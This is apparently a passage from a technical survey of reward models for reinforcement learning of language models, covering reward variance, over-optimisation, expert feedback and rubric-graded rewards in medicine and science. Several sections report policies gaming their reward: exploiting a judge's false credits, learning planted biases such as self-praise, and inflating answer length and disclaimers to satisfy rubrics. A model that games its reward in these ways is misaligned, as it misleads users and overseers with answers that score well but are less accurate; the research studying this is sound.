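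### Four responses and two reward models

Suppose the policy writes four responses, labeled A to D from best to worst. One reward model ranks all six pairs correctly, but its scores span only 0.003 points. Another spreads its scores more widely but swaps B and C, so its accuracy is five out of six, or 83%.

| Response | Narrow score | Minus mean | Divided by spread | Wide score | Minus mean | Divided by spread |
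|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.503 | +0.0015 | +1.34 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| B | 0.502 | +0.0005 | +0.45 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.501 | −0.0005 | −0.45 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| D | 0.500 | −0.0015 | −1.34 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

If the update uses each score minus the group's mean, the wide model pushes the policy towards A about 267 times as hard as the narrow one. The variance of its scores is 68,000 times as large, so if every prompt looked like this one, the theorem's minimum training time would be about 41 times as long with the narrow model. The wide model's mistake about B and C has little effect by comparison.

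GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the effect in exact arithmetic. Both models now push towards A and away from D with almost equal force, and the narrow model is better to train on because it also gets B and C right.

The division also magnifies scoring noise. With a random error of about 0.001 in each score, neighbouring responses in the narrow model would swap places about a quarter of the time, while the wide model's order would stay the same. Division can't separate responses with tied scores, which are common when a judge's grades cluster closely.

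Razin and colleagues used RLOO in their main experiments. Like GRPO, RLOO compares responses to the same prompt, but it does not divide by the spread of their scores. They also tried GRPO with four public reward models, though not with the shrunken ArmoRM. When they trained Pythia-1B with GRPO, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in gold reward, 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. That fits the idea that variance matters less once GRPO has rescaled the scores, though four reward models are too few to establish it.

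### Errors that help

Some of a reward model's mistakes also matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their theory, the push on a response equals its current probability times its advantage, so a common response of middling quality can gain probability much faster than a rare excellent one.

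One of their simulations has five possible responses. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. Three bad ones have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the push on the best response is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The policy shifts quickly towards the mediocre response and then stalls, because once it writes almost nothing else, there is little variance in reward left to learn from.

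If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average reward falls to −0.9. The push on the best response becomes 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the push on the mediocre one becomes slightly negative, so the policy goes straight to the best response. This error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the gold reward:

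- A high score for a bad response is harmful, because the policy can learn to produce that response. This is ordinary reward hacking.
- A middling score for a bad response is harmful if the policy writes it often, because the policy can stall there.
- A wrong score below the policy's current average usually does no harm, since the response loses probability anyway. The exception is a response that is in fact among the best.
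- A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect.
- A low score for a common, mediocre response can help.

The fourth of these is less reassuring than it sounds, because the proof covers a fixed length of training, and the highest starting probability it allows for such a response falls exponentially with that length. This is compatible with the planted-keyword experiments in mathematics, where a trigger that was uncommon at first could take over.

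The case for helpful errors also depends on the assumption that responses have nothing in common. If the mediocre response shares features with the best one, moving the policy towards the mediocre response can also bring it closer to the best. A fair essay and a good essay on the same topic presumably share a lot, so helpful errors may be less common in writing than in the simulation.

The stalling does occur in real language models, at least on tasks a program can check. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, one much easier than the other. When each instruction earned half a point, the policy learned only the easy one. When it earned a point only for following both, it learned both in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of instructions, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A graded reward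 is therefore not always better than a binary one, although Wei lists continuous reward among the properties that make a task easy to train on.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

If errors differ this much, a score that counts them all equally may be a poor guide to training. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models and again used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They report that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2, with its preferences relabelled by ArmoRM, tended to improve the policy less. The rank correlations calculated from their tables are about −0.24 and −0.40 for two Llama models and −0.89 for an OLMo model, but +0.18 for a Qwen model.

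With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy, the top reward model in the published RewardBench 2 ranking, which scores 84.1, raised the gold reward by 0.238, the second-smallest gain of the 13. RM-Gemma-2B, which scores 30.6, raised it by 0.329, the second-largest gain.

These comparisons depend on the gold reward. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RM-Gemma-2B did slightly better than the Skywork reward models when ArmoRM was the gold reward. When a Skywork model was the gold reward, RM-Gemma-2B's gain was 0.330 and the other Skywork models' gains were 0.503 to 0.533. A gold reward may be biased towards reward models that resemble it. However, in the 3B experiment, a GPT-4 judge from neither family also rated RM-Gemma-2B's policy higher. That policy won 76.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, compared with 67.7% for the policy trained with the benchmark's leader.

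The most extreme result came from a small reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. It ordered 82.8% of pairs from the training prompts correctly, a higher share than seven of the other 12 models, and it was the best of the 13 for training the OLMo policy. But when it was used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the resulting model won only 0.9% of comparisons with the original model. The reward model's score of 39.0 on RewardBench 2 was some warning, but no single score could show that it would work so well for one policy and so badly for another.

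Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen, and they found a milder one. A reward model from the Tulu project was the best of four for training a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had fine-tuned themselves, but the worst, by a small margin, for training Meta's instruction-tuned version.

Malik and colleagues had given a similar warning when they released RewardBench 2. They found that a reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, they caution that choosing the reward model with the top benchmark score does not ensure a good policy, and that results can get much worse if the reward model and the policy come from different model families. This difference makes sense because best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks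 the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

Shared ancestry is only a rough guide to how well a reward model will train a policy, though. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B did best for both Llama policies but also for the Qwen policy. The benchmark's top-ranked reward model, also built on Llama, did poorly with both Llama policies.

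In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues found that a smaller judge trained a better policy than a larger one, which might look like another case of accuracy misleading developers. The judges marked whether answers to science questions met a list of weighted criteria. The larger judge, with 8 billion parameters, wrote out a yes or no for each criterion. The smaller one, with 1.7 billion, used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and gives a probability. The policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.594 with the larger judge and to 0.643 with the smaller one, and the larger judge took 10.7 times as long to mark the answers.

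But the smaller judge was also more accurate on these science questions. It scored 0.835 for agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, where 1 is perfect, and the larger judge scored 0.609. The larger judge was slightly ahead only on a separate set of general prompts, by 0.888 to 0.875. So the result supports measuring accuracy on the task at hand and doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. The probe's probabilities may also have separated the answers more finely than yes-or-no verdicts, but the comparison changes both accuracy and the type of score at once.

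### Over-optimisation

Reward variance mostly affects how fast a policy improves. In an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can improve before the reward model's errors start to make it worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies on the proxy rewards and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

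They plotted the gold reward against the policy's distance from its starting point. The distance, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the trained policy's probabilities differ from the original ones. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data for each reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the curve was

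$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy reward keeps rising. In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak comes at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone by about 2.7 times that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward would peak at a distance of 4.5 and return to its starting level at 12.2. It therefore matters a great deal when optimization stops, but the right point can't be found by watching the proxy reward.

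Larger reward models and more comparison data raised the peak gold reward. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not raise the gold reward reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. The experiment dates from 2022 and used another model as its gold reward, so the fitted constants are weak evidence of how people would judge current systems. The shape of the curve has held up better. It is consistent with DeepSeek's decision to limit preference rewards to R1's last 400 steps, and it explains why later work tries to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes.

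Accuracy matters more over longer training. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reach a given gold reward at a smaller distance from the starting policy. A reward model with high variance and low accuracy can raise the gold reward faster at first but do worse as training continues. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the four public reward models in their experiments and always produced the largest rise in its own score, but when used to train Pythia-1B, it produced the smallest rise in the gold reward.

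### Better predictors

The simplest improvement is to measure a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses to the prompts that training will use. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but not on Pythia's worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

Adding variance to accuracy sometimes improves the prediction further. A plain average of the two correlated at 0.94 with the early gain in gold reward for Pythia-2.8B, and at 0.89 for Pythia-1B. The correlation dropped to 0.29 when Pythia-1B had first been fine-tuned on the reward models' training data, which left the reward models with similar variances and made them hard to distinguish.

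Shang and colleagues tried a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted success better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have yielded the best of the 13 for both Llama policies but the third-worst for OLMo.

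Given these results, a short trial run is probably a safer test than any score computed in advance. Developers could train the actual policy for a few hundred steps, measure the gold reward at intervals, and compare reward models at equal distances from the starting policy. This should catch a failure as severe as InternLM2's with Llama, if it appears early enough. A short trial can't locate a later peak in gold reward, so developers would have to keep measuring through the full run. For open-ended work, they also need a gold reward that reliably measures quality, which may mean paying people to read what the policy writes.

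## Expert feedback on short stories and research plans

Developers could do without a learned reward by paying experts to score every rollout. The difficulty is the amount of grading.

### What it would take to grade everything

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers reviewed research ideas of roughly 900 to 1,200 words. A review took 32 minutes on average and included about 230 words of comments. At half an hour each, reviewing 100,000 rollouts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Training runs are often much larger. NVIDIA reports about 1.2 million rollouts for its open model Nemotron 3 Super, which would take about 300 working years to review. Professional work may also take longer than half an hour to review. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from real occupational tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison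 of finished work.

The cost of expert feedback depends on who gives it. The researchers earned $25 per review, so 100,000 reviews would cost $2.5 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Senior professionals cost far more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of legal work from practising attorneys and valued the time given through partner firms at $1,000 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 half-hour grades would cost $50 million.

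Money can't fully remove the delay. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a training step of 256 prompts with 16 responses each, or 4,096 rollouts. If 256 experts each graded 16 responses a day, one step would take a full working day. The 1.2 million rollouts would take about 293 working days, which is more than a year. Training also couldn't continue for weeks while the grades came in. NVIDIA's engineers kept the machines that generate rollouts at most one step behind the latest model, because a longer lag can reduce accuracy.

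Experts also disagree with each other. In *GDPval*, two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If one deliverable in every pair is better and experts make independent mistakes, each expert is right about 82% of the time. A majority vote of three would then be right about 92% of the time, at three times the cost. Agreement on the research ideas was much lower. When half of the reviewers picked the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with them 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure gave 66.0% and 71.9% for two machine learning conferences, where reviewers read finished papers.

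Random disagreement among experts mostly makes training more expensive, as random verifier errors do in mathematics. But some experts disagree because they value different things, and averaging more of their grades only gives a more precise estimate of what the group prefers on average.

Some developers use expert time only at the start. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026), experts write tasks with criteria or answers, and tests or a model judge then grade every rollout. Developers can instead have experts judge a small sample of the policy's work, then use those judgments to train a reward model that grades the rest.

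### Learning from a few human judgments

This second approach goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without the usual reward. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model trained on these choices scored the policy, and people kept judging new clips as the policy improved.

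People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Each judgment took three to five seconds, and each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed. They estimate that a learned reward model reduces the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

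The feedback had to continue during training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

The savings were large partly because the clips were quick to judge. If each comparison had taken half an hour, the backflip would have required 450 hours of human time. But the policy trained with human feedback on the game Qbert never learned to beat the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing out of context. A judge who saw only two sentences of a story would have the same problem.

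### A stronger model in the expert's place

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, applied a similar approach to writing. To measure how much expert time a method saves, they had to compare it with a run in which an expert grades everything. That would be impractical with people, so they used a strong language model as the expert and trained a weaker one. The gap in ability between the two models stands in for the gap between human experts and the models they supervise.

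In the first setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words from topics of one to five words. Training used 500 prompts and evaluation used 150. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, served as the expert. For each story, it wrote a detailed critique, reasoned about what score to give, and assigned one from 0 to 100.

In the second setting, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote plans for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. For each plan, it received a real research proposal and had to describe the best first experiment in about 1,000 words. The plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further design decisions, and the work had to take a full-time researcher no more than about a week. There were about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans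 on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded samples. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They treat these gains as the most that training could achieve and express every other result as a share of them:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score reached} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with direct expert reward} - \text{starting score}}$$

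The researchers then tried using no expert grades in the reward. The proxy was an untrained copy of the policy's own model, with the same grading instructions as the expert. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps, and the researchers needed occasional grades from the expert to tell when to stop.

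### Updating the proxy by changing its prompt

To improve on this, Ye and Benton repeated a cycle:

1. The policy trains on the proxy's scores.
2. Every 50 steps, the expert grades about 100 new outputs to show whether the policy is still improving.
3. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, training stops. The expert then writes critiques and scores for fresh outputs from the current policy.
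4. The researchers use this feedback to update the proxy, and training resumes.

The checks in step 2 matter because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse once it had happened.

The easiest way to update the proxy is to change its prompt. Ye and Benton gave the expert model ten outputs, with its own grades and the proxy's, and had it write a grading guide to bring the proxy's judgments closer to its own. They generated 20 guides for stories and 10 for plans, then averaged the scores from the best three.

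For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert samples, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training used. Nearly all the gain came by the end of the first update, though the researchers ran four rounds. For plans, it recovered about 35% with roughly 30 times fewer samples, but the proxy with its original prompt had already recovered 39%, so the guides didn't help Haiku with plans.

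Most of the expert's work went into measurement. Each guide drew on only ten graded outputs, but choosing among the guides took 800 for stories and 960 for plans. Ye and Benton chose the guides whose scores correlated best with the expert's across outputs for the same prompt. The reasoning behind this is that a small update changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, so the expected change in the expert's score is approximately

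$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \, A_{\text{proxy}}\right]$$

where η is the size of the update, *R* is the expert's score and *A* is the proxy's advantage. If the proxy and the expert tend to agree, the average product is positive and the expert's score should rise.

The correlation was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but forecasts based on it were too optimistic and usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or overly long text, may be responsible. A policy can develop these failures quickly, but the formula only describes the effect of a very small step.

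Choosing the most informative outputs for the expert to critique didn't help either. Ye and Benton tried outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither choice beat a random sample. Targeting did work in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), where a language model labelled pairs of chat responses or summaries and people reviewed only the pairs it had probably mislabelled. This matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Targeting may have helped there because the task was to correct thousands of labels rather than to find a handful of examples for a prompt.

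### Updating the proxy by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning worked much better. It trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique, deliberation and score. Ye and Benton updated the proxy at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

| Proxy | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples saved | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
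| Original prompt | 8% | not comparable | 39% | not comparable |
| Prompt with a grading guide | up to 35% | about 50 times fewer | about 35% | about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, smaller budget | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, larger budget | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | a smaller saving |

The smallest budget for stories began with 3,000 graded samples and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. With 64 rollouts per step, that is 1,500 expert grades for every 32,000 rollouts, or just under 5%. The largest budget began with 20,000 and added 10,000 after every 800 steps. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning the proxy on few samples reduced its agreement with the expert.

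These savings would greatly reduce the work for human graders, but it would still take thousands of hours. The 50-fold saving suggests that direct training on stories used about 150,000 expert samples. If each took half an hour, that would be 75,000 hours. A 20-fold saving would reduce this to 3,750 hours, which is nearly two working years for one person or two weeks for a team of 50. Recovering the whole gap, with a threefold saving, would take 25,000 hours.

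The delay shrinks further because the experts work in batches. On the smallest budget, each update needs 750 hours of grading, which 50 experts could do in two working days. Training would stop for those two days every 500 steps instead of at every step.

Fresh feedback was as important here as it had been in Pong. Ye and Benton used proxies from successive rounds of a run to train new policies from scratch, one policy per proxy. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which was based only on the untrained policy's outputs, did not. All the proxies matched the expert's judgments about equally well on early outputs, but the later proxies matched them better on outputs after several hundred steps.

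### Why critiques worked better than scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's score without using the critiques. They trained it on as much data as the largest fine-tuning budget for stories, which had been enough to recover the whole gap. But the policy over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, which then dropped again as the policy changed.

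A likely reason is that a score does not show which features of the work it was based on. Suppose the expert gives 40 to a story with a clichéd ending and 70 to a shorter one with a restrained ending. From the scores alone, the proxy could learn to favor shorter stories, and the policy would soon learn to write very short ones. If the expert also criticizes the clichéd ending, that rules out length as the explanation, and the proxy can apply the same criticism when the policy starts writing different stories.

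The idea that text is a richer signal dates back to at least 2023, when *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* criticised RLHF for using only binary comparisons, which convey little information. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues trained models on written feedback and matched a standard reinforcement learning method on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

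Ye and Benton's most direct evidence comes from a variant in which the proxy never saw the expert's scores. They showed the proxy a story and the expert's critique and had it write its own assessment and score. They then fine-tuned it to produce similar assessments without the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as when the proxy also saw the scores, so the critiques evidently contained nearly everything useful in the expert's response.

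But the comparison with bare scores is confounded, because the score-only proxy read a story and output a number directly, whereas the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of their advantage may come from reasoning at grading time rather than from the critiques. A proxy that reasons in writing but learns only from the expert's scores could separate the two effects, but Ye and Benton did not include one.

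### What changes with human experts

Claude Opus 4.1 graded all the stories, with no human experts involved. Its instructions were to value logical coherence and dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, so it applied the same tastes to every story. Its grades were still noisy. Repeated grades of the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, enough to put two stories whose quality differs by 5 points in the wrong order about one time in five. A panel of human editors would have more varied tastes, and their disagreements would add to each editor's own inconsistency.

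People may also find it harder than a model does to give scores out of 100. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because their human judges gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference when practising attorneys judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys both compared pairs and scored the documents against a list of criteria. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the scores, and the comparisons took less than half as long. Scoring against a list differs from giving one overall grade, but the result is a reason to prefer the variant that needs only critiques, because a human expert could explain what is wrong with a story without choosing a number.

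The experiments are also small, covering two tasks and two policies with only one or two runs per method. Results varied noticeably between reinforcement learning runs on the same data. The savings could be quite different for a ten-page legal brief or a novel.

The ceiling is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.1 both supplied the rewards and measured the results, so some of the 39-point gain may reflect the policy learning what that model scores highly. No independent reader checked how much better the stories were. Longer direct training led to mode collapse, in which a policy's outputs become nearly alike. Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop the run, and every percentage in their results depends on that choice.

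Cheaper grading would not fix the collapse, because an expert who scores stories one at a time can't tell that a story closely resembles the previous thousand, and may give all of them high marks. To discourage repetition, the reward would have to depend on how a story compares with the policy's other work.

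## Rubrics graded by a language model in medicine and science

With a rubric, experts do most of their work before training. Someone writes a weighted list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model then checks every rollout against the list. Each check answers a narrow question, such as whether the answer recommends a certain dose, so it should be easier to get right than an overall grade. This method suits medicine and science because answers in those fields can be several paragraphs long but contain many settled facts.

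### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, later a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, define the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. With a single criterion, that the final answer matches the reference, this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

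One of the medical prompts describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection can cause harm. A language model turned this reference answer into seven criteria. Two invented answers in the table show how the scoring works. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

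| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 (essential) | met | unmet |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | unmet | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 (important) | unmet | met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 (important) | unmet | unmet |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 (important) | met | unmet |
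| Says the results mean severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 (optional) | unmet | unmet |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 (pitfall) | unmet | met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The safer answer scores only slightly higher. A careless judge might also credit Answer A with the fourth criterion, because it shows the steps, and with the sixth, because it says the acidosis is severe. That would raise its reward to 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51, and training would then favour the dangerous answer.

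The reward can also be wrong when the judge makes no mistakes. An answer that meets all seven criteria and then invents a drug interaction still scores 1, because no criterion covers false statements. An answer that makes a good case for a different dose loses 19% of the available reward, because the rubric takes its dose from one reference answer.

### What rubric rewards gained

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 prompts in each field and had OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 responses per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

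In the version that worked best overall, the judge received the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula. Compared with a judge that gave the same kind of rating without a rubric, this version raised the score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, by up to 31% in relative terms. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was 7%. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

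A judge that compared each answer with the reference answer did nearly as well as the rubric method. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which helps separate the effect of the reference answer from that of the rubric.

| What the judge sees besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
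| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone adds 7.8 points, a rubric written without one adds 8.1, and the combination adds 12. So rubrics help even without a reference answer, but they help more when an expert has already answered the question.

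The weights mattered less than one would expect from the formula. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models write poor pitfall criteria because a policy's mistakes are hard to anticipate.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the 31% gain may come from it scoring some answers too generously. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence of real improvement because that benchmark has an answer key.

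### When the judge misreads the answer

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), which tests what happens when a policy trains against GPT-4o-mini for longer. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They did two training runs in each field, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

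On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false positives. In science, it marked 19.8% of all criteria as met when the panel's majority judged them unmet, and made the opposite error on 4.4%.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini judged larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters in medicine, their shares also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

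The share could rise somewhat without any gaming, because a policy that has stopped improving earns fewer genuine new credits while the judge's random errors continue. But the HealthBench scores, which came from another judge and physicians' rubrics, also fell after their initial rise. With GPT-4o-mini, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

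Of 53,447 misreadings that gave false credit, 36% credited answers that met only part of a compound criterion, as when Answer A left out the lower dose. Another 35% credited claims that the answer implied but never stated, and 29% credited answers that covered the right topic without making the required point. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both models. Language-model judges have also accepted nearly empty answers.

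Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the turning point without an outside judge. They had the policy generate answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, while the training reward kept rising to the end. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

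None of this isolates a single cause, because a real judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the answer's real quality, *B* is the judge's bias towards certain features of the text and ε is random noise.

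Since nobody can observe the three parts separately in a real judge, Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. An answer that the ordinary judge scores at 0.4 then gets 0.9 if it contains self-praise, and beats a plain answer scored at 0.8.

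They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. The timing closely followed how the favoured feature related to quality in the first 60 steps. Exploitation began early when the feature appeared about as often in good answers as in poor ones, or slightly more often, and late when it was more typical of poor answers. These results suggest that a policy will exploit a bias soonest when it favours something that often accompanies good work, even though such a bias may look harmless in an audit.

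On HealthBench, training with the ordinary judge raised the policy's score from 42.8% to 47.4%. Training with the bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4%, and training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1%. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so milder biases in real judges may take longer to do damage. The ordinary judge, which Wang and colleagues used to measure quality, also has biases.

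### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether accurate grading is enough. They had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with the original model's answers, once using the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons produced a clear winner by majority vote in 432 cases. The panel preferred the trained policy in 86% of these cases when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model in 82% when it didn't. (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%.) The same three models made both comparisons, so misreading by the training judge can't explain the reversal.

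In ratings on a seven-point scale, also given without the rubric, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics help to explain this. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and the false claims that come with the extra length lower its score only slightly.

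This evidence has two weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with a more balanced rubric, so they present the link between the rubrics' make-up and the decline as a correlation. For the comparison without a rubric, they also told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it biases the comparison against the kind of answer the rubrics had encouraged.

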